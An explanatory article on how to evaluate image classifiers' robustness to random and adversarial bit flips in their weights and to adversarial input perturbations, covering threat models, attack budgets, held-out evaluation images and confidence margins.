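# How to evaluate neural network robustness to bit flips and adversarial attacks

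## What bit errors and adversarial attacks do to a network

Robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when something disturbs it. The network calculates an output, such as the label "truck", from an input, such as a photograph. The calculation uses many numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stored in a computer's memory. The network can make mistakes if the bits that encode the weights flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, either by accident or because an attacker flips them. An attacker can also cause mistakes by altering the input while leaving the weights intact. Evaluators test robustness by making these changes on purpose and counting the resulting mistakes.

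Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) describe one of the most detailed test procedures for bit flips in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. They trained image classifiers to withstand bit flips and then attacked the classifiers.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Computers usually train networks with floating-point numbers, which cover a huge range of sizes. Chips built to run networks cheaply often store each weight as a short integer instead, a conversion called quantization. An integer of m bits can take 2^m values, so 8 bits give 256. The plainest scheme that Stutz and colleagues tested starts from a range, −q_max to q_max, wide enough to hold every weight, and cuts it into equal steps of size

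Δ = q_max / (2^(m−1) − 1).

The chip stores each weight w as an integer, w/Δ rounded down, where Δ is the step size. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored integer by Δ.

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and each gets 8 bits. The step is then 1/127, or about 0.008. A weight of 0.5 is 63.5 steps long, so the chip stores 63 and reads back 0.496. In the usual encoding of signed integers, two's complement, the highest bit counts for −128 and the others count for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. Here is what single flips do to that one weight:

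| | Stored bits | Integer | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 00111111 | 63 | 0.496 |
| Lowest bit flips | 00111110 | 62 | 0.488 |
| Second-highest bit flips | 01111111 | 127 | 1.000 |
| Highest bit flips | 10111111 | −65 | −0.512 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by one step, about 0.008, which is on the scale of the rounding from quantization. Flipping the highest bit changes the weight by 128 steps, about 1, which is half of its range, and also changes its sign.

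These shifts grow in proportion to q_max. One unusually large weight widens the range, so a flip in any other weight does more damage, which is a reason to give each layer of the network its own range. Shrinking all the weights together doesn't improve robustness by itself, because the shifts shrink in proportion to the weights, and rescaling usually doesn't change a network's decision.

Bit errors can distort a network's weights far more than rounding does. For an 8-bit model, Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33.6 decibels for rounding alone, meaning that the weights have about 2,300 times the power of the rounding noise. When 1% of the stored bits flip, the ratio falls to −0.65 decibels, and the noise has more power than the weights. Training can also compensate for rounding, which stays the same once the weights are final, whereas random bit errors occur afterwards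 and differ from chip to chip.

Floating-point weights are also vulnerable to bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number uses five bits for an exponent, which sets the number's scale, and flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. An 8-bit integer limits the damage because a flip cannot move the stored value outside the integer's range.

### Where the flips come from

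Accidental bit flips largely result from efforts to save energy. Fetching weights from on-chip memory takes much of a chip's power, and designers want to lower the supply voltage because power falls with its square. But manufacturing leaves some memory cells weaker than others, and below a certain voltage the weak ones start to fail. The failure rate then rises exponentially as the voltage drops (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*). A network that could tolerate flips in 1% of its bits would let the designer cut memory energy by roughly 30%.

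A memory cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at every lower one too, but the positions of weak cells vary more or less at random between chips. Stutz and colleagues therefore model random bit errors as flips that strike every stored bit independently with the same probability p, the bit error rate. Each random draw of flipped bits, called an error pattern, represents one chip. Some real chips don't fit this model. In one that Stutz and colleagues profiled, the errors line up along columns of the memory. The researchers accept the mismatch because fitting the model to a few measured chips would risk tuning the network to those chips alone. Common error-correcting codes are not enough at a bit error rate of 1%, because they repair only one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and about 13.5% of words contain two or more.

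Deliberate flips come mostly from Rowhammer. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, arranges the bits in rows, and refreshes the charges many times a second. If a program opens the same row enough times between two refreshes, charge leaks out of the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker never writes to those rows and needs no permission to. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a discrete graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. The attack produced only eight flips across four banks of memory on an Nvidia A6000 card, but a single flip in the exponent of a 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by between 56 and 80%.

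That attack assumed that the card's error correction was off. *GPUThor* (2026), from the same Toronto group, targets cards with error correction on, and hammers rows in uneven patterns to get far more flips from the same kind of memory. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that, on workstation cards including the A6000, it defeats the error correction Nvidia had been recommending against Rowhammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers found no flips on two other memory types, HBM and GDDR7, and says the attack matters most on cards that several customers share. Adversarial bit flips, which an attacker chooses for the damage they do, are therefore a practical threat on some hardware, though an attacker cannot flip any bit he likes in real memory.

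### Altered inputs, and two kinds of error

An attacker who cannot alter the memory may still control the network's inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system produce wrong outputs. The trained weights stay unchanged. For images, researchers typically require the altered image x′ to lie within a small distance ε of the original x. Under the most common choice of distance, no pixel may change by more than ε, so that a person would still give the image the same label.

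Evaluating robustness is pointless unless the attacker's changes are limited, since an attacker who may do anything can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues give bit flips in the weights as an example of what an unconstrained attacker might do, and put them outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. A threat model defines in advance the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The largest permitted change is the attack budget, also written ε, and for weights it is a number of flipped bits.

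The strictest assumption about an attacker's knowledge is white-box access, meaning the attacker has the complete network, including its weights, and understands how any defence works. This follows a long-standing principle in security engineering that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. A network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. Stutz and colleagues make the same assumption for bit flips, where the attacker also knows the details of the quantization.

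A network's clean error is the share of test examples it gets wrong without any perturbation. Its robust error is the share it gets wrong after the perturbation, including those it would have got wrong anyway. With ten classes of equal size, a network that gives the same answer for every image has an error of 90%, so a robust error near 90% means that the network under attack is about as accurate as one that ignores its input.

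Robust error conceals a difference between the two kinds of attack. An attacker who alters inputs can make a different change to every image. An attacker who flips bits has to settle on one damaged set of weights, and every image then passes through it. In symbols, with L the loss (a number that is large when the network is confidently wrong), y the correct label and w′ the damaged weights, the attackers pursue

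inputs: average over examples of [ max over x′ of L(f(x′; w), y) ]

weights: max over w′ of [ average over examples of L(f(x; w′), y) ].

If one perturbation fools the network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, an attacker who perturbs the inputs can use whichever works on each image and reach 100% error, while an attacker who perturbs the weights must pick one for all images and reaches 50%.

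### Projected gradient attack

Both maximizations have too many possible solutions to try them all. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights has 44 million bits, and there are about 10^22 ways to flip three of them. The standard shortcut is the projected gradient attack, which repeats three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss. This is the list of slopes that tells, for every pixel or every weight, which direction of change would raise the loss and how steeply. One backward pass through the network yields all of them together.
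2. Move the pixels or weights a short distance in that direction.
3. Return to the allowed set. If the move has broken the attack budget, replace the result with the closest point that respects it. This is the projection.

For images under a per-pixel limit, the third step is simple: it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. Bits are harder to handle because a gradient describes smooth changes and a bit has only two states. Stutz and colleagues take the second step in floating point, quantize the result, and then project it in two stages. They first keep the changes to the ε weights that changed most (ε is now a count) and restore the rest. Then, in each changed weight, they keep only the highest flipped bit. For example, if the weight from the table had changed from 63 (00111111) to 60 (00111100), two bits would differ, and the projection would keep the higher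 flip and store 61 (00111101).

This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because it climbs from its starting point and can stop at a local maximum.

### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack succeeds, there is nothing left to argue about. Anyone can load the damaged weights, or feed in the altered image, and watch the network fail. When an attack fails, there are two explanations. Perhaps no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or perhaps the search missed it, and the failure alone cannot tell an evaluator which. The highest robust error that any attack has reached is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case for the examples in the test. The real figure may be the same or higher, and it cannot be lower. (Carlini and colleagues express this the other way up, as an upper bound on robustness.)

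Random testing is a poor way to find a network's worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so the tester will almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. A 50% chance would take about 690 million trials. An attacker can instead follow the gradient towards the failure. Random sampling works well for estimating average performance, where a few hundred draws often give a decent estimate, but there is no comparable shortcut for the worst case.

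The number of bit flips needed to break a network depends on the attack as well as the network. Stutz and colleagues recount that the researchers who proposed binary weights, each restricted to two values, as a defence against bit flips reported that an attacker needed 541 flips to break their network. A later attack, which pushed predictions towards one chosen label instead of just seeking errors, broke the same defence with 35.

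Sometimes a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the damaging perturbations. This is called gradient masking. The projected gradient attack then searches in unhelpful directions from its first step, and the measured robust error is misleadingly low. Such failures are not rare for input attacks. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences were shown to be wrong soon after publication. A mathematical proof can put an upper bound on the robust error by showing that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer on a given set of examples. Such a proof is better evidence than any attack, but Carlini and colleagues found that this approach was often intractable even for networks of modest size.

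### Four networks to test

The main experiments of Stutz and colleagues use CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and a network of about 5.5 million weights. They trained it in several ways, of which four matter most:

- RQuant trains normally but quantizes more carefully, with a separate range for each layer that need not be centred on zero, unsigned integers, and rounding to the nearest step.
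- Clipping adds a hard cap on the size of every weight during training, for instance 0.05 in either direction.
- RandBET adds random bit errors to the weights during training, on top of the cap, so that the network learns from both intact and damaged copies of itself.
- AdvBET keeps the cap and trains on adversarial bit flips, which a short projected gradient attack finds afresh at each training step.

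Weight clipping protects a network against random bit errors, although reducing the scale of the weights does not help by itself. Stutz and colleagues attribute the protection to redundancy. Training favors confident predictions, which require large outputs from the last layer. A network with small weights can produce large outputs only by combining the contributions of many weights, so losing any one of them matters less. To test this, they trained a clipped network to be less confident, and most of the protection disappeared.

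With no bit errors in their weights, the four networks each have a clean error between 4 and 6%, so a chip designer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer one to another.

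## Fixing the threat model and the attack budget

The four networks look alike when undamaged, and which one is most robust depends on how much damage the test allows. The claim "this network is robust to bit flips" is too vague to test because it doesn't state how many flips. If a tester breaks the network with a thousand flips, its maker can reply that the claim only covered smaller numbers. If the claim covers any number of flips, every network fails. Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, claims of robustness are often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

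A test could refute the following claim: an attacker who has the AdvBET network's weights and gradients, and who flips at most 320 of its stored bits and at most one per weight, cannot raise its error above 30% on a stated set of 9,000 test images. Stutz and colleagues reached 26.22% with that budget, which is consistent with the claim, but finding one set of 320 allowed flips that raises the error to 31% would refute it.

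### Goal, knowledge and permitted change

The attacker's goal determines which mistakes count. Stutz and colleagues count every wrong label equally. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, whose maker may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Overall error would then be a poor measure, because bit flips that make the detector call every program malicious would raise the error without helping an attacker get malware through.

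A defender can keep some secrets even when attackers have white-box access, much as cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide their keys. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each prediction qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A chip maker who relied on hiding where each weight sits in memory would have to meet the same standard. Stutz and colleagues assume that attackers know the memory layout.

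The permitted change includes where bits may flip. Stutz and colleagues trained one network with random flips in its weights and a separate weight cap for each layer. Its error was 6.36% when 1% of its weight bits flipped, but 22.4% when 0.5% of the input image bits flipped instead. Their adversarial tests cover only the weights, so they can't support claims about flips in inputs or intermediate results. The right test also depends on what the attacker controls. If an attacker can lower a chip's voltage but can't choose which bits flip, the test should use random bit errors at a high rate.

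Evaluators should write down the threat model and attack budget before running any attack, because anyone who has already seen the results can pick the budget at which their own network looks best.

Researchers who try to refute a defence must also keep to its threat model. If a paper claims its defence is robust to changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues require an attack paper to break it with changes within that limit. An attack outside the threat model doesn't refute the claim, but it can be useful research, since it may show that the defence has little practical value.

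### The formal budget for bit flips

Write v for the list of integers in memory, v_i for the integer that encodes weight i, and v′ for the list after the attack. The Hamming distance d_H is the number of bits in which two such lists, or two integers, differ. The attacker in Stutz and colleagues' threat model may choose any v′ that satisfies

d_H(v′, v) ≤ ε, and d_H(v′_i, v_i) ≤ 1 for every weight i.

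In words, he may flip at most ε bits in total and at most one in any weight. His white-box access includes the gradients.

The one-per-weight rule excludes any attack that flips two bits of the same weight. For example, the chip stores the weight from the earlier table as 63 (00111111). The attacker may flip its highest bit, which gives −65, but may not also flip the third-highest bit to reach −97 (10011111).

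Stutz and colleagues allowed at most one flip per weight to simplify the projection. The number of flips then equals the number of changed weights, so two simple stages are enough. Without this rule, the projection would have to compare a second flip in one weight with a first flip in another.

Memory chips don't enforce the rule of one flip per weight, but it probably limits the attacker very little. More than 99% of the ways to choose 320 bits from this network already put them in 320 different weights. A second flip in the same weight also tends to do less damage. Flipping the highest bit changes a weight at least twice as much as flipping any other bit, so after flipping it, an attacker can usually cause a bigger change by moving to another weight in the same layer, unless the first weight is unusually sensitive and he wants to push it further. An attacker who ignores the rule can still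 do any damage found under it, but a network that is robust under the rule may not be robust against him.

In another respect, the threat model makes the attacker stronger than a real one, because it lets the attacker flip any bit, while Rowhammer can flip only some. Stutz and colleagues chose this deliberately, reasoning that it makes sense to test against a slightly stronger attacker.

### Budget and effort

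The attack budget limits what the attacker does to the network. Attack effort is the computation he uses to decide what to do, such as iterations, restarts and queries. A white-box attacker does this work in advance on his own copy of the network and can take as long as he likes. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000, and they mention a case that required a million iterations. They advise evaluators to assume that the attacker will take as long as necessary.

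A robustness claim can therefore reasonably limit the attacker to 320 flips, but not to 320 flips found within 100 iterations. Otherwise, an evaluator could make a network look more robust by searching less. Stutz and colleagues attacked their Clipping network with two methods, each allowed 320 flips. An older method, the bit flip attack (BFA), raised the network's error to 24.96%, and their own attack raised it to 60.76%.

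Some attacks run for more iterations when they have a larger flip budget. Stutz and colleagues ran BFA with five flips per iteration, so it ran for 32 iterations with a budget of 160 flips and 192 with a budget of 960. Their own attack runs for 100 iterations whatever the budget, and each iteration takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds. 80 restarts therefore take less than half an hour, and a determined attacker could use a thousand times as much computing time.

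A threat model can include a limit on queries if the defender enforces it. For example, the defender may cut off an attacker who can reach the network only through the defender's server. A query limit makes no sense for an attacker who already has the weights.

### How large is a budget of 320 flips?

In the CIFAR10 network, with its 5,498,378 weights of 8 bits, a bit error rate of 1% flips about 440,000 bits on average. A budget of 320 flips is about 0.0007% of the bits, so the random errors outnumber the adversarial flips by almost 1,400 to one. Stutz and colleagues nevertheless found far more damage from the 320:

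| | Random bit errors, p = 1% | Adversarial bit flips, ε = 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flips | about 440,000 | at most 320 |
| Robust error, RQuant | 32.05% | 91.18% |
| Robust error, Clipping | 7.18% | 60.76% |

The attacker's advantage comes from choosing which weights to hit, not simply from flipping high bits. One in eight random flips also lands on a weight's highest bit, which makes about 55,000 such flips, 170 times the attacker's budget.

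Unlike the attack budget, the bit error rate fixes only the average number of flips. At p = 1%, the actual number typically varies by several hundred from chip to chip. Random errors also don't follow the one-per-weight rule, and at this rate about 15,000 weights receive two or more flips.

To compare networks of different sizes, an evaluator can match either the number of flips or the fraction of bits flipped. Stutz and colleagues do something in between. They allow up to 320 flips in a network of about 1.1 million weights for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and up to 640 in their CIFAR10 network. They justify the higher limit by the CIFAR10 network's larger number of weights. But that network has five times as many weights and only twice the budget, so its attacker can flip less than half as large a fraction of the bits.

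This choice can reverse a comparison. The binary-weight network from the previous section needed 541 flips to break and had about 4.3 million weights. The RandBET network needed 2,253 flips on average before BFA could push its error above 90%. By count, RandBET is four times as robust. If each binary weight occupies one bit, however, 541 flips are 0.013% of that network's bits, while 2,253 flips are 0.005% of RandBET's, and now the binary network looks more robust. As a fraction of weights, the figures are 0.013% and 0.041%, and RandBET leads again. (The attack that later needed only 35 flips makes the binary network look worse on every measure.)

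A count is the better measure for adversarial flips, because an attacker has to obtain each flip from the hardware, and targeting a larger network doesn't give him more of them. A fixed fraction also allows too many flips in large networks. The fraction that gives 320 flips on CIFAR10 would give about 466,000 in a language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights. A rate makes more sense for random errors, because lowering the voltage affects every memory cell and a bigger memory collects more errors. Evaluators should still report the number of weights and bits so that readers can convert between the two measures.

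### One budget, a curve or the smallest perturbation

The simplest score is the robust error at one value of ε. An evaluator can also plot robust error over many values of ε, or look for the smallest perturbation that makes the network fail. With altered inputs, the last two are closely related. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network mislabel image x, with d(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. Then

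robust error at ε = share of images with d(x) ≤ ε.

An attack that looks for the smallest change therefore gives the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator can sort the distances and count how many fall within each ε, while an attack built for a fixed budget has to run again for each ε.

Suppose network A first fails at a distance of 4 on every image, while network B first fails at 2 on half of the images and at 8 on the other half. With a budget of 3, the robust error is 0% for A and 50% for B. With a budget of 5, it is 100% for A and still 50% for B. A is therefore the better choice if the expected attacks have size 3, even though B has the larger average distance (5 versus 4) and the lower error at a budget of 5.

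Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for such reversals among real defences. They tested 30 image classifiers meant to resist altered inputs, 20 for CIFAR10 and 10 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They attacked each network on 1,000 images and used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to rank the networks at ten budgets. When they measured changes by Euclidean length, 17 of the 20 CIFAR10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied. When they limited how much each pixel could change, all 10 ImageNet networks moved at least two places.

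Rankings can exaggerate small differences, though. At the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR10 networks were within 1.6 percentage points of one another, so a slight change could move a network up several places. With the per-pixel limit, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order reversed at a budget above the usual one. The choice of distance could matter much more than the budget. The CIFAR10 network that ranked first under the per-pixel limit ranked sixteenth of 20 under Euclidean distance.

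Scionis and colleagues propose a score that needs no chosen ε. They run a combination of attacks that look for the smallest change, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as a query. For every image they then find the network that held out longest, and they treat these best results together as an ideal defence. Their Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a network's accuracy curve by the area under the ideal one. Since the area under such a curve equals the average of d(x), this comes to

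index = (average d(x) for this network) / (average over images of the largest d(x) that any network achieved).

Six of their eight rankings, one for each combination of distance and image collection, stayed the same at all three levels of effort. But the index depends on which networks are in the comparison, and it gives equal weight to every budget, including ones that no attacker would use. Two CIFAR10 networks had robust errors of 28.9% and 41.1% at the usual Euclidean budget, but the index puts the second slightly ahead, by 60.4 to 59.5. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider where on the curve robustness matters most to them, so users still have to choose a budget. They also acknowledge that all of their attacks rely on gradients and so cannot fairly test a defence that masks gradients.

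They also suggest rejecting a new network early if its accuracy curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new network's curve. But a better attack might also lower the established network's curve, so this shortcut shows that the new network is less robust to these attacks, but doesn't prove that it is truly weaker.

There is still a good case for a fixed budget, because every network faces the same limit, a single figure from a later attack can refute the claim, and the evaluator can concentrate the whole search on the budget in the claim. Scionis and colleagues' results give some support to the last point. They tested their attack combination on 13 networks they had not used to design it. Under the per-pixel limit, the 12,000-query version did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 over the whole curve,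 but on only 5 at the usual budget, which is what AutoAttack was built for. With Euclidean distance, their combination did at least as well on all 13, even at the usual budget. A sensible evaluator names one budget in advance for the claim and publishes the curve around it.

With bit flips, a curve takes more work. Since all images share one damaged network, no image has a smallest perturbation of its own, and there is nothing to sort. The evaluator can look for the smallest number of flips that takes the error above 90%, as in the figures of 541 and 2,253, but he then has to choose that threshold instead of ε. For a curve, he has to attack again at each budget. Stutz and colleagues did so at four budgets on CIFAR10, with these robust errors:

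| Network | ε = 160 | ε = 320 | ε = 480 | ε = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQuant | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipping | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| RandBET | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| AdvBET | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

The ranking of RandBET and AdvBET reverses at each successive attack budget. They are within three percentage points of each other at three of the budgets, but AdvBET leads by almost eight at 320 flips, the budget used in the paper's abstract. A reader of only the abstract would expect AdvBET to be clearly more robust, but the full table gives much weaker support for that.

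The table also stops too early to show where three of the networks fail completely. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. Such a point must exist for images, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no network can do better than guess. If a network's measured accuracy is still better than guessing at that budget, the attack contains a mistake.

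### Larger budgets cannot do less damage

An attacker who may flip up to 320 bits may also flip only 240, so the worst-case robust error cannot fall as the budget ε grows. The robust error that an attack finds can fall, because the search may miss harmful bit flips at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. Such a drop proves that the search was incomplete. Checking for drops requires no further experiments, since the numbers are already in the table.

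On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, Stutz and colleagues found, for example, that the robust error of RandBET was 99.94% at ε = 240 but 99.51% at ε = 320. If both figures come from the same test images, the drop reflects a weaker search at ε = 320 rather than sampling noise, because the flips that gave 99.94% were still available and would have given the same error again. The better estimate at ε = 320 is therefore at least 99.94%. An evaluator can correct for this by carrying the highest error found so far forward to every larger budget, and can improve the search by starting it from the best flips found with a smaller budget.

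The correction changes nothing important here. Guessing among 200 classes gives an error of 99.5%, so the network is useless at either budget. BFA's results on CIFAR10 contain similar dips, all near 90%, which is the error from guessing among ten classes. A dip in the middle of the curve would be more worrying, because missing flips there could make an unusable network seem usable.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a search was thorough. An attack that finds only half of the possible damage at every budget also produces a steadily rising curve. A curve made by sorting the smallest distance found for each image always passes, however poor the attack, because the share of images with d(x) ≤ ε cannot shrink as ε grows.

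The check doesn't apply to random bit errors, because there the robust error is an average over error patterns, not the error under the worst one. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on a single fixed error pattern with 2.5% of the bits flipped. Its error was 7.87% under that pattern but rose to 14.14% when only a subset of the same flips remained, amounting to 1% of the bits, because the network had learned to work with that particular set of faults.

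## Choosing the examples to attack and the examples to score

An attacker can overfit bit flips to the images he uses to find them. Suppose he uses a single photograph of a truck. He can probably find flips that make the network classify it as a ship, which gives an error of 100% on that photograph. The same flips might ruin the network's accuracy overall or leave almost every other prediction unchanged, and he can find out only by running the network with those flips on other images.

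Evaluators therefore need two sets of labelled images. They search for flips on the attack examples, then measure robust error on evaluation examples that played no part in the search. Stutz and colleagues took both sets from the test data, so the network had trained on neither. They searched on 100 images and scored on 9,000 others. With w′ for the damaged weights and L for the loss, the two steps are

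search: choose the allowed flips that maximize the sum of L(f(x; w′), y) over the 100 attack examples

score: count the share of the 9,000 evaluation examples that the network with weights w′ gets wrong.

Bit flips found using only 100 images can do a lot of damage. With 160 such flips, the RQuant network misclassified 91.18% of the 9,000 images. According to Stutz and colleagues, the easiest way to raise the error is to make the network give every image the same label. Flips that do this don't depend much on the details of the 100 images, which is likely one reason they also work on the 9,000.

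A larger attack set might lead to more damaging bit flips, because its gradient better reflects images in general. An evaluator can check this by computing the robust error after the flips on both the attack examples and the evaluation examples. If the error is much higher on the attack examples, the flips fit those examples too closely, and a search on more images would probably find more damaging flips.

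### When the two sets overlap

Testing bit flips on the images used to find them overstates the attack's strength, much as testing a network on its training data overstates its performance. The measured robust error is higher than the error the same flips would cause on new images, so the network looks weaker than it is.

For example, suppose 1,000 different sets of flips would each cause an error of exactly 20% on an unlimited supply of new images. On a sample of 100 images, the measured error typically misses 20% by about 4 percentage points. If the 1,000 measurements vary independently, the highest will be about 33%. An evaluator who picks that set of flips and reports 33% overstates its error because of chance, and on 9,000 fresh images the same flips would cause an error close to 20%. A real search chooses among far more than 1,000 sets.

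The overlap also changes what the result means. Let R(v′) be the error that flips v′ would cause on an unlimited supply of new images, v* the worst flips within the budget, and v̂ the flips that the search found. Then, on average over the choice of images,

scored on fresh images: measured error = R(v̂) ≤ R(v*)

scored on the attack examples, after a perfect search: measured error ≥ R(v*).

The second line holds because a perfect search does at least as much damage on the attack examples as v* does. Apart from sampling error, a score on fresh images is a lower bound on the worst case. A score on the attack examples is not a bound in either direction, because it is too high after a perfect search and may be too low after a poor one.

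A small overlap between the attack examples and the evaluation set does little harm. If Stutz and colleagues had scored all 9,100 images together, and bit flips that cause a true error of 20% had made the network misclassify all 100 attack examples, the measured error would have been less than one percentage point too high. Overlap can seriously distort the result when the attack examples make up much of the evaluation set.

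Some claims cover only a fixed set of images, like the earlier example of an error below 30% on a stated set of 9,000. Bit flips chosen using those same images can fairly refute such a claim, because it covers no others. But a chip maker usually wants to know how the network will perform on the images it processes in use, and the evaluator needs to estimate that with images that weren't used to choose the flips.

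### Altered inputs and the defender's own choices

An attacker who alters inputs can tailor the change to each image, so evaluators attack and score the same images. But if the attacker must choose one change for all images, such as a sticker meant to work on any road sign, the change can overfit to the images used to choose it, just as bit flips can. Evaluators then need one set of images for choosing the change and another for scoring it.

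A separate set is still necessary for anything the defender tunes. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained networks to be unsure about altered images, so that the system could reject any prediction whose confidence fell below a threshold. If they had set the threshold using the same altered images they scored, they could have placed it just above the network's confidence on most of them. The measured robust error would then have been lower than the error on new images.

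They avoided this by dividing the 10,000-image CIFAR10 test set by position. They attacked the first 1,000 images to measure robust error and used the last 1,000 to set the confidence threshold. They measured clean error on the first 9,000, which include the attacked images. This overlap is harmless because nobody tuned anything on those images. They set the threshold using only unaltered images, choosing a value that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones passed.

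This threshold is set using few images. The calibrated network classifies about 900 of the last 1,000 correctly, and 1% of those is nine images. On new images, the threshold might therefore reject roughly 0.5% to 1.7% of the correct predictions instead of 1%. A larger tuning set would narrow that range.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele gave two rival detectors in the same comparison an advantage by training the final stage of each detector separately for every type of attack. The detectors still had robust errors of 94.1% and 99.0% on CIFAR10 under the per-pixel limit, compared with 68.4% for the calibrated network, so the unequal tuning can't explain the calibrated network's lower error.

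Holding out images for one choice doesn't stop other choices from being fitted to the test images. The calibrated training has a setting, ρ, that controls how quickly the network should lose confidence as the change to an image grows. Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared seven values of ρ by their robust error on test images and found that 10 worked best on CIFAR10. Choosing a value this way can make the final error slightly too low, although here 10 and 12 tied at 63.0% and 8 was only 2.3 points worse. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they kept 10 even though its error was 38.5% and 6 gave 32.8%, so they did not choose the value with the lowest error there.

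Choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, needs the same care. A defender who attacks twenty checkpoints and publishes the one with the lowest robust error should measure that error again on other images. Checkpoints can differ a lot under attack. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct the faces in a network's training data. A separate recognition network identified the right person in 88.1% of the reconstructions from an undefended network, but in 63.4% when training had stopped early. Stopping early lowered the network's ordinary accuracy only from 95.8% to 91.7%.

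### How many images to score

Even with clean splits, a robust error measured on a sample of images differs by chance from the error on all images of that kind. If the measured error is r and the sample has n images, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √( r(1 − r) / n ).

In percentage points, this gives:

| Evaluation examples | r = 50% | r = 15% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±7.0 | ±4.3 |
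| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.2 | ±1.4 |
| 9,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.7 | ±0.5 |

If the measured robust error on 100 images is 50%, the true robust error could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many images.

Evaluators use small samples for altered inputs because they have to attack each image separately. For each type of change, Stutz, Hein and Schiele ran two gradient attacks with many restarts, which together take 21,000 steps per image, or 21 million steps for 1,000 images. They also ran several attacks that don't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues also used 1,000 images per network in 2026.

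The bit flips found by one search can be tested on every image. Stutz and colleagues ran 80 restarts of 100 iterations each on 100 attack examples, which took 800,000 gradient computations on single images. Each evaluation example then needs one forward pass per damaged network. Scoring 9,000 images for all 80 restarts takes 720,000 forward passes, so an evaluator has little reason to score only a few hundred images.

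For random bit errors, results also vary between error patterns, but testing more patterns can't make up for having too few images. Stutz and colleagues prove a bound on how far the true average error can exceed the measured one. With a million error patterns and 10,000 test images, the excess is at most 4.1 points at 99% confidence, and with 100,000 images it would be at most 1.7 points. The bound is looser than the margins in the table because it holds for any error rate and doesn't rely on an approximation.

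These margins cover only the choice of evaluation examples. They don't cover flips that the search missed, the bias from reporting the worst of many restarts, or differences between training runs of the same method.

### Comparing two networks on the same images

The gap between two networks has a wider margin than either error alone. If an evaluator tests each network on its own sample, the margin on the gap is

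±1.96 × √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/n ),

which comes to about ±4.4 points for two errors near 50% and 1,000 images each.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared two versions of adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images. One version altered half of the images in each training batch, and the other altered all of them. On CIFAR10, the robust error was 62.7% when half were altered and 59.9% when all were, which they describe as a slight improvement. This 2.8-point gap is smaller than the margin of error of about 4.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. On SVHN, the errors were 56.0% and 48.3%, a 7.7-point gap that is probably not due to chance.

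The same calculation helps with the earlier comparison of RandBET and AdvBET, whose ranking reversed at each successive attack budget:

| Attack budget | Network with the lower error | Gap in points | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 flips | RandBET | 0.54 | ±1.0 |
| 320 flips | AdvBET | 7.64 | ±1.3 |
| 480 flips | RandBET | 0.82 | ±1.5 |
| 640 flips | AdvBET | 2.93 | ±1.2 |

RandBET's two leads are within the margin of error, so they may be due to sampling chance, while AdvBET's two leads exceed it. The data are therefore consistent with AdvBET being at least as robust as RandBET at all four budgets.

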